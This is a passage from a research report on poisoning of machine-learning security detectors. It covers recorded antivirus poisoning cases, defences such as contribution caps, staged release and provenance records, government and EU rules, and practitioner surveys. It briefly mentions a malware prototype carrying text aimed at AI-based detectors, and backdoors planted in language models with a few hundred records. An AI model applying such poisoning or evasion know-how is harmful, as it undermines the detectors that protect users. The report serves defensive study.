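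Secondary sources describe more than one case of poisoning through VirusTotal. *How data poisoning attacks corrupt machine learning models* (Constantin, 2021) refers to reports from 2015 that attackers used VirusTotal to get harmless files flagged as malicious. Those reports match the campaigns Reuters covered, not the ransomware variants McAfee found. AVID's *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023), an entry in another database, repeats MITRE's description and credits McAfee, so it isn't independent confirmation.

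More recent examples are hard to find. None of the latest 26 cases in MITRE's catalogue, added between December 2025 and July 2026, involves a poisoned intrusion, malware or fraud detector. Most concern language models and the agents built on them. The closest case is a malware prototype from 2025 that contained text meant to make AI-based malware detectors report that they had found nothing. This was an attempt at evasion, not poisoning, and it failed on the models researchers tested.

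This record also has no first-hand accounts of poisoning from payment companies. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' description of card fraud detection, written with Worldline, covers drift and late labels but not poisoning.

### Why recorded cases are a poor sample

The antivirus cases that did clear harm all involved false alarms, which may reflect what people notice more than what attackers prefer. Customers complain within hours when an antivirus product blocks a printer installer, but there may be nobody to complain when poisoning makes a detector miss an intrusion.

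Even an operator with full access to its own data may not be able to tell whether it was attacked. After the 2013 campaigns, Microsoft searched three months of records for signs that someone had used the same weakness before. It found six suspicious events, none conclusive. Security executives told Reuters that the damage was hard to assess because antivirus products produce false alarms for many other reasons.

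Slow attacks are probably under-represented too. If operators noticed 80% of abrupt campaigns but only 10% of slow ones, ten of each would lead, on average, to a record of eight abrupt campaigns and one slow one.

Failed attacks may leave no trace, and victims may hide successful ones to protect their reputations. The reports also omit how many detectors were exposed to attack, so nobody can calculate a base rate from them. Four large attempts on Gmail in one winter provide almost no evidence of how often attackers target a regional bank. The lack of a published attack on a bank's fraud model is also only weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

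### Limiting what one source can contribute

The accounts give more detail on the controls that operators recommend. Most of these controls check the data or the finished model at some point between collection and release. None of the accounts measures how much poisoned data a control stopped, so readers can only infer what it would catch based on how it works.

Bursztein first recommends preventing a small group of users or internet addresses from supplying a large fraction of the training data. A system can cap the number of examples it accepts from each user, or give less weight to each additional one.

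Suppose honest users submit 950,000 reports between two retrainings. An attacker would need to submit 50,000 to account for 5% of the total. Without a cap, one account could submit them all, but with a cap of ten reports per account, the attacker would need 5,000 accounts. The cap is useful protection against a gradual shift because the proven limit on how far poisoned data can move a mean depends on the attacker's share of the data.

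Giving less weight to a user's repeat reports has a similar effect. If the second report counts half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on, 1,000 reports from one account count as about 7.5. Spread evenly over 100 accounts, they count as about 293.

Caps are much less effective against poisoning that needs only a small number of records. If 250 records were enough for a backdoor, as in Souly and colleagues' language models, an attacker facing a cap of ten records per account would need only 25 accounts. Bursztein notes that restrictions on users encourage attackers to buy accounts and addresses on an active black market. In a network detector, a cap per address could also exclude much of the honest traffic from a busy server or an office whose staff share one address.

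### Holding new data back

A delay before training gives the operator time to learn more about the data. Cardholders can dispute payments in that time, and a vendor can see whether a submitted file ever appears on customers' computers. Microsoft had never seen the altered harmless files outside the submissions, so such a check might have exposed them, but the false detections appeared a day after the files arrived.

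Much malware is in use for only a short time, so delay is harmful. Batchelder and Jia give this as a reason for automating the process. They also warn that attackers can pose as customers and send fake reports, although Microsoft found none when it looked at reports arriving through the anonymity network Tor.

Holding data back before training on it helps most when a poisoned record has a false label that someone will later correct, or when the attack causes an obvious burst of similar records. It doesn't help with fraud the cardholder never notices, or with clean-label poisoning.

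### Testing the new model before release

Bursztein recommends a "golden dataset" of known attacks and normal content that every new model must classify accurately before it goes into service. This should catch poisoning that causes a large, general loss of accuracy. Hyrum Anderson of Microsoft told Constantin that when performance drops sharply after retraining, it probably doesn't matter whether the cause was an attack or a bad batch of data, because the operator can detect the problem either way.

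A backdoor passes this test unless the dataset contains the trigger. Targeted poisoning passes unless the dataset contains enough records of the kind the attacker is targeting to affect the score. The dataset also goes out of date, as a trusted set does. After a legitimate change, a good new model might do worse on old examples than the model it replaces.

Refreshing the dataset from shared sources creates another risk. Two of the altered files from the 2013 campaigns ended up in the August test set of AV-Test, which tests antivirus products. Vendors had sent the files to services that pool samples, and those services passed them on to AV-Test. If the testers had labelled the files as malware, an antivirus product would have lost marks for correctly treating them as harmless.

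In a silent run, which Bursztein calls a dark launch, the new model processes the same live traffic as the old one, but only the old model's decisions take effect. The operator then examines where the two disagree, without relying on old examples. Bursztein also suggests backtesting, in which the new model processes past data.

Silent runs are good at revealing abrupt changes, including those in kinds of traffic missing from the reference set. They are poor at revealing slow poisoning, because each version differs only a little from the last. As with drift detectors, comparing against a much older version would reveal more but also pick up legitimate adaptation. Silent runs also don't reveal a backdoor until the attacker sends traffic with the trigger.

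### Freezing updates and asking an analyst

In *Best practices for robust AD with resilience to adversarial interference*, Abstractions Lab recommends freezing an anomaly detector's updates when the data drift in an unusual way, and requiring an analyst's approval before the detector accepts a large change in what it treats as normal. It also suggests an alert when an important feature changes by more than 20%. The lab develops the detection software it recommends and gives no test results for this advice.

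Whether a gradual change triggers an alert depends on what the new data are compared with. In the earlier example, an intruder makes a server's nightly traffic grow by 5% a week. A system that alerts on changes above 20% never detects this growth if it compares each week with the one before, but it does in the fourth week if it compares traffic with a fixed starting point.

Legitimate backups that grow at the same rate would trigger the same alert. But an analyst can ask the person who runs the server whether the backups have grown, which is impossible to tell from traffic volumes alone. Human approval is therefore one of the few controls that could distinguish slow poisoning from drift, provided that alerts are rare enough for analysts to investigate properly.

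The lab also advises operators to assume that 1% to 5% of their training data is contaminated and to set the outlier filter accordingly. Its current release has no built-in way to enforce that setting. An operator who followed the advice would discard at least 1% of the data even without an attack, and could still miss a backdoor whose records look ordinary.

### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, the new model first makes real decisions for a small share of users or traffic, and the operator extends it to everyone if it works well. Bursztein mentions testing on a fraction of traffic as an alternative to a silent run. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of security in machine-learning operations, describes an approval step before release that combines automated tests with manual review.

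Staged release limits the damage from errors that people report quickly. If an update would wrongly block a program on 300,000 computers, releasing it to 1% of customers first would limit the error to about 3,000. Missed fraud takes longer to show up. If a system handles a million payments a day and 0.2% are fraudulent, a 1% stage contains only 20 frauds a day, and cardholders may take weeks to report the ones the model misses. A two-day stage would end before most of those reports arrived.

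Rollback puts an earlier version back into service. It works well when the operator notices the problem soon after a release. With slow poisoning, the operator may not know which version was the last good one. If the poisoning began six weeks ago and the operator keeps only the last four weeks of versions, every stored version is affected.

Operators also have to remove the poisoned records, or the next retraining will reintroduce the same errors. Andrew Patel of the security company F-Secure told Constantin that this means examining past data to find all the bad samples, removing them and retraining a version from before the attack. Patel considers this infeasible with large amounts of data and many attacks, and says that the models never get fixed. Microsoft's eight-hour correction in 2013 was probably easier because it could withdraw three specific detections, whereas an error spread across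 a neural network's parameters can't be removed by deleting a single rule.

### Records of where data came from

That clean-up is more practical if the operator stores the source and arrival time of every training record. After finding one poisoned record, the operator can look for others from the same account or address, remove them together and retrain from scratch. An attacker who uses many unrelated accounts is harder to trace.

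After 2013, Microsoft began to require companies that share samples to attest where the files came from. It also stopped its automated rules from giving credit to other vendors' detections, which would address the copying that Kaspersky Lab had demonstrated. Reuters reported in 2015 that false positives had become much less of a problem, partly because companies relied less on competitors' verdicts. AVG stopped receiving bad samples after it introduced special filters and improved its detection engine. These outcomes are encouraging, but the attackers may have stopped for other reasons.

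Records of where data came from don't show whether the data are trustworthy. A payment can have an accurate history and still be an unreported fraud. Cryptographic signatures are similarly limited, because they reveal tampering with stored records, such as an insider changing labels, but not poisoned data that an outsider sent through the normal channel.

### Official advice

Government guidance covers many of the same controls. The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and Britain, recommends a signed log of data changes that users can add to but not delete from. Before each training run, the operator should verify the database's certificate, and abort the run and audit the data if the check fails. The agencies also advise operators to sanitise data before every training run and to repeat their validation whenever new data or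 user feedback enters the model. Repeated validation suits live detectors much better than a single test before launch.

The advice on drift is harder to reconcile with the advice on poisoning. The guidance recommends retraining regularly on the latest data to deal with drift. It also recommends removing statistically unusual records before training to prevent poisoning, but after a legitimate change, the latest honest records are often the unusual ones.

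Some of the agencies' own examples of drift could happen overnight, such as a data feed switching from miles to kilometres, or a merger changing which staff access which files. These examples don't fit the agencies' rule that gradual change suggests drift and abrupt change suggests an attack.

Another recommendation is to add clean data until it outnumbers the poison. This should work against a gradual shift, but Souly and colleagues' results suggest that it may do little against a backdoor. The guidance also includes using authoritative sources where possible. This is good advice for purchased datasets, but an intrusion detector has to learn from traffic that anyone can send.

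NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), instead classifies attacks and mitigations and gives them common names. An operator could use these categories to record which kinds of poisoning each release check covers, and would probably find that several checks cover availability poisoning but few cover backdoors. Neither document is binding on private companies.

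### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act sets binding rules on data poisoning, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate the training data.

The same article requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to deal with any such feedback loops. For example, a fraud system could miss a fraud, record it as genuine and then train on that record. The article doesn't specify how much poisoned data a system must withstand or what test it must pass.

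These duties don't apply yet. An amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate (The National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

Most of the detectors discussed here will probably remain outside Article 15 even then. The Act lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but exempts those used to detect financial fraud. A bank that also used its fraud-detection model to decide who gets a loan could lose that exemption.

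For intrusion detectors, the relevant category is safety components of critical infrastructure, such as water, electricity and important digital networks. The Act's introductory text excludes components used solely for cybersecurity, but gives systems that monitor water pressure as an example of a safety component. The category would therefore exclude an ordinary network detector, but it might cover a detector like the one Kravchik and colleagues attacked if a waterworks also used it to prevent physical damage.

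## Surveys and interviews with practitioners

Companies decide which attacks and controls to make public. Researchers who run surveys and interviews can offer anonymity, so they also hear from organisations that publish nothing. But most of the people they have questioned build models for purposes other than security.

### Which attacks practitioners fear and report

In 2020, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues published interviews with 28 organisations about attacks on machine learning. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) reports that poisoning was the organisations' largest concern, although many saw attacks on machine learning in general as futuristic. *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) reports that most of the 28 also lacked tools to protect their models.

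Grosse and colleagues then ran an anonymous survey of 139 practitioners, about 11% of them in IT security and 5% in finance and insurance. Before naming any attack, they asked which security problems were most pressing. Respondents mentioned poisoning seven times and evasion three times. They mentioned data problems, such as leaks and the handling of sensitive records, 52 times, and conventional security, such as access control, 35 times.

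Poisoning did better when participants read descriptions of five attacks and rated how relevant each was to their work. It received the highest average rating, but it was also listed first in every questionnaire, and the researchers suspect that participants got tired and rated later attacks lower. Some participants also gave a high rating to an impossible attack that the researchers had invented as a check. The ratings therefore support the 2020 finding only weakly.

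The 15 participants from IT security companies rated backdoors as significantly more relevant than the other participants did. They also rated ordinary poisoning higher, but that difference could be due to chance. One participant who used AI for security wrote that tampering with training data was among the best ways for attackers to evade the system. Fourteen people considered poisoning irrelevant because outsiders had no access to the training data, which was the most common reason. Eight doubted that anyone would bother, and five relied on a person who reviewed the data.

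Twenty-four participants said that someone had circumvented their AI systems. Only five of them described attacks on machine learning itself, of which three were evasion and two were poisoning. The others described data breaches or conventional attacks, or gave too little detail to classify. One participant who described poisoning said only that someone had retrained systems to give false outputs. The other said that a partner company's employees, who were labelling training data, felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. A bank that pays contractors to investigate alerts could face a similar risk, and limiting what outsiders can submit would not help.

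Another participant described something close to poisoning, but without an attacker. One family of malware had become so common in the training data that the retrained model performed worse than the old one, which affected its deployment. The participant blamed a badly configured filter. This is only one anecdote, but it comes from the kind of system this report covers.

The survey gives little information about defences. Participants could choose from seven measures: documentation, guidelines, mitigations, fail-safe plans, a human in the loop, incident response and security testing. Those who had studied attacks on machine learning ticked about 3.5 on average and the others 2.7. Someone who ticked "mitigations" might have meant an outlier filter or a stricter password policy, so the answers don't show how many organisations check their training data for poisoning.

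### Who can reach the training data

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 271 practitioners, conducted between April and July 2023. 71.6% said outsiders could not access their training data, and 6.6% said outsiders could.

Data from public sources can also be poisoned before it is collected. Among the practitioners who said that outsiders had no access, at least 42% took 1% or more of their training data from public sources such as the internet, and 10% took over three-quarters of it from such sources.

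Grosse and colleagues compared the answers with the assumptions in published attacks, using a review by Cinà and colleagues that focused on image recognition. In 13 of the review's 16 poisoning papers, the attacks altered 10% to 30% of the training data, and in the other three they altered more. The table adds one poisoning paper from outside the review.

| Share of training data | Poisoning papers altering this share | Backdoor papers altering this share | Practitioners with this share from public sources |
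| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 30.3% |
| Under 10% | 1 | 12 | 20.4% |
| 10–30% | 13 | 20 | under 10.7% |
| Over 30% | 3 | 0 | under 30.3% |
| No answer | – | – | 20.7% |

The range that researchers studied most therefore seems to be the rarest in practice. This may be partly because the questionnaire offered "10%–15%" and "25%–50%" but nothing in between. A practitioner who took 20% of the data from public sources had no correct option, and the gap covers half of the range from 10% to 30%. The gap also makes the two estimates in the table rough.

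The broader criticism that many papers assume the attacker controls too much data is still convincing. The share of data from public sources is normally an upper limit on what one attacker could alter, since someone who controls a single website controls very little of the data gathered from the whole internet.

### Why the access figures do not fit live detectors

Customers and fraudsters produce every payment used to train a bank's fraud model. The bank could still truthfully say that outsiders have no access to the training data, because they can't open the database, and that none of the data comes from public sources. The operator of an intrusion detector could give the same two answers about traffic that anyone can send. The 71.6% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how many live detectors are open to poisoning.

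The figures for backdoors have the same problem. Only 4.7% of the practitioners reported that third parties had access to the training data and the model's inputs, both of which a backdoor requires. Sending traffic to a network detector can provide both kinds of access.

The criticism of large poisoning shares applies more to fraud detection than to intrusion detection, because a fraudster has to get every poisoned payment authorised. On a small network, an attacker might well generate 10% of the traffic at a quiet hour. Tests on intrusion detectors should therefore probably include both very small and fairly large shares.

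The sample also limits what the survey can show about detectors. Only 13.7% of the participants worked in cybersecurity and 4.8% in finance and insurance, or about 37 and 13 people. Grosse and colleagues did not break down access to data by industry. Even if they had, a figure near 50% among 37 randomly sampled people would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. The sample was not random, because the researchers recruited through social media, online communities and personal contacts. In addition, many people in cybersecurity companies work on products other than detectors.

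Almost half of the survey's participants (48.1%) took models that others had trained and trained them further on their own data. The supplier of such a model could plant one of the lasting backdoors that Guo and colleagues designed. The survey doesn't show whether operators of intrusion and fraud detectors use outside models as often.

### Why companies do not deploy defences

Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers to find out why so few companies defend their models. They recruited through Upwork, a website for freelancers, and did not mention security in the advertisement, to avoid over-representing people interested in it. The interviews lasted 80 minutes on average. Nearly half of the participants had never heard of attacks on machine learning, and all but one had never implemented a defence.

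None of them monitored a model for such attacks, and only one had tested a model's resistance to them before release. Several watched accuracy or waited for customers to complain. One company sometimes compared its current data with data from a month earlier, a simple form of drift detection that slow poisoning could evade.

Some participants said nobody was in charge of protecting the models, while others assumed it was the job of the security team, the web developers or the company's owner. Data collection teams often did not know how the modelling team would use the data, and the modelling team did not know what checks the data had passed. Several participants treated data from inside the company or from a client as safe without knowing whether anyone had checked it.

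This separation is a particular problem for poisoning, because the attack enters through data collection but the harm appears only after release. In a bank, investigators may notice that a certain kind of fraud has stopped appearing in their alerts but not know that the model was retrained the week before. The modelling team knows the retraining date but may not hear about the missing alerts.

Participants also mentioned time, money and accuracy. One estimated that a company would need three or four specialists and millions of dollars a year. Another said that a bank would not accept a defence that made its predictions less accurate, because errors cost it money. A third thought that customers would accept some loss of accuracy if the project would otherwise collapse. A fraud team would likewise have to decide whether to accept the loss of accuracy from a filter that discards rare but genuine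 frauds.

None of the participants knew of a ready-made defence. Several would have looked for one in the software libraries or cloud services they already used. One said that reproducing results from research papers was never straightforward. Better packaging might increase adoption, but a packaged filter would still need a cut-off and a trusted set suited to each operator's data.

These interviews are good evidence that such barriers exist, but Mink and colleagues chose participants for variety and did not try to measure how common the barriers are. The participants' projects included sales forecasts, property valuations, speech recognition and product recommendations. None of the listed projects was an intrusion, malware or fraud detector, though one participant did not disclose the application. Teams that build security detectors are unlikely to think security is irrelevant to their work.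 Split responsibilities and a shortage of time seem more likely to affect them.

### What security staff want from their tools

A separate study, *Everybody’s Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, questioned people much closer to live detectors. Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 security practitioners, recruited between November 2021 and September 2022. Seven were managers and only two were analysts; the rest were engineers, developers, researchers and a penetration tester, who attacks systems, with permission, to find their weaknesses. Fourteen had used or designed machine-learning tools for classifying security events.

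Ten of the 18 interviewees named accuracy as a factor in choosing a tool, ten named ease of use, and only four mentioned resistance to attack. The interviews were open-ended, so someone who didn't mention a factor may still care about it, but the counts suggest that a vendor would struggle to sell a detector on its protection against poisoning.

False alarms mattered most to participants, who said that customers would throw out a tool that produced too many but were more forgiving of missed attacks, partly because another tool might catch them. Most poisoning of a detector aims to make it miss something, so it causes the kind of error that these buyers tolerate. A defence that raises more false alarms, as the best one in Paladini and colleagues' bank experiments did, adds to the kind they don't. Staff would notice the extra alarms every day but might never see the theft that the defence prevented.

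Many participants ran machine-learning tools alongside hand-written rules. One researcher estimated that rules could make over 90% of detections in industry, leaving the model to find patterns that people can't see. This may limit the damage from poisoning, because an attacker who poisons the model still has to get past the rules. The rules protect least against the subtle attacks that operators bought the model to catch.

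Participants considered rules less vulnerable to poisoning because analysts write them by hand. That is reasonable for hand-written rules, but Microsoft's antivirus system generated rules automatically, and in 2013 outsiders misled it into producing faulty ones. A company that generates rules from incoming data needs some of the same checks as one that retrains a model.

### How analysts investigate alerts

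Many proposed defences depend on analysts to check the trusted set, label drifted records or approve large changes in what the detector treats as normal. Analysts would have to do this on top of the alerts they already handle. One manager in Mink and colleagues' study knew of nobody who acted on an alert without investigating it first, so even an accurate filter would take up staff time with every record it flagged.

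Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic examined this workload in *99% False Positives*, a 2022 interview study of analysts in security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation for attacks. Mink and colleagues use its distinction between two kinds of false alarm. In the first, a rule matches what its author intended, but the event is legitimate, as when an administrator runs a scanning tool that intruders also use. In the second, the detector has made a mistake.

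The distinction matters if analysts' verdicts become training labels. An analyst who closes the administrator's alert as harmless is correct about that event, but a model retrained on that label may learn that the scanning tool is harmless whoever runs it. An intruder could then use the tool without raising an alert. Recording the reason for each verdict would let the operator leave such cases out of the training data.

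Analysts' trust also depends on whether they can understand an alert. Participants found it hard to interpret a model's output, but also complicated rules that somebody else had written. The interviewers showed them four kinds of explanation: the features behind a decision, the model's confidence, similar past examples, and the history of the file or computer involved. Most participants expected each kind to help.

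Similar past examples could also help expose poisoning. One engineer said they would investigate both packets if the detector flagged one after letting an identical one through. The reverse case would be more useful here, since a retrained detector that accepts what its predecessor blocked may have learned from poisoned data. It may instead have corrected an old false alarm, so someone would have to check the records.

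A researcher in the study asked for a way to see how attacks had changed since the last model, instead of just retraining on the latest data. A summary covering several months could make slow poisoning easier to notice. Others worried that explanations would overload them or be wrong. A convincing but false explanation could lead an analyst to dismiss a real attack, and that verdict might then enter the next training set.

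One participant suggested showing analysts how colleagues had prioritised similar alerts. This would save time but make their verdicts less independent. If the first analyst wrongly dismissed an alert and 20 others followed that example, the training set would contain 21 wrong labels that appeared to confirm each other.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, report a ten-minute online survey of 12 professionals. They recruited some at a 2023 conference and others through a university's alumni network, so the answers may date from well before the paper's publication in February 2026.

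Five of the 12 participants had come across security weaknesses in machine-learning projects. Of the eight who had experience with neural networks, five chose poisoning through large amounts of malicious data as the most likely attack on such networks. This fits the concern about poisoning in the older studies, but one different answer would change the result by 12.5 percentage points. Two participants recommended filtering data before training, especially for chatbots. It is unclear from the published results whether anyone did this for an intrusion or fraud detector.

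*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025) reviews existing research rather than reporting a new survey. In one of the studies it covers, by Boenisch and colleagues, almost two-thirds of practitioners rated security as important or very important, but 24% had not heard of any of the listed attacks, which included poisoning and evasion. Appel proposes adding a security section to the standard documents that describe models and datasets. Someone would have to update that section each time a detector was retrained, and Appel notes that developers often lack time for documentation.

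### Questions for operators of retrained detectors

Researchers have asked practitioners which attacks they fear, who can access their data and what they want from security tools. Some questions have come close to covering poisoning defences, but they have not produced usable answers. In the 2023 survey, Grosse and colleagues asked how likely participants were to notice an attack and how easily they could judge the quality of their training data. The answers clustered around the middle of the scale, and the team left them out of its analysis.

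Neither of the two large surveys included a question about retraining, although the retraining schedule can determine whether an attack is practical. One manager interviewed by Mink and colleagues estimated that a machine-learning model in security lasts 90 to 120 days, or perhaps six months. If the water-plant detector were retrained every four months, the slowest successful attack on it would take 13 years. But a backdoor that entered a model in a single retraining could stay there for four months.

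A survey of people who run these detectors could fill the gap by asking:

- how often they retrain, and on how many days of past data;
- how long they wait for labels, and what label they give a record that nobody has questioned;
- whether anyone checks new records before training, and how many hours a week this takes;
- whether they limit how much data one account or address can contribute;
- whether they have ever rejected or withdrawn a retrained model, and what was wrong with it.

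Researchers would probably learn more from the last question than from asking about attacks, because an operator can know that a model got worse without knowing why. In Grosse and colleagues' survey, the malware filter that went wrong came to light when a participant described a bad model rather than an attack.

Finding enough participants would be difficult. Mink and colleagues needed almost a year to recruit 18 people and relied heavily on personal contacts and paid freelancers. A bank may also hesitate to reveal its retraining schedule, since in Ventura's simulations, attackers who knew the schedule stole far more when retraining was weekly. An anonymous survey could ask for broad ranges, such as daily, weekly or monthly. These would be precise enough to design realistic tests, but of little help in timing an attack on a particular bank.
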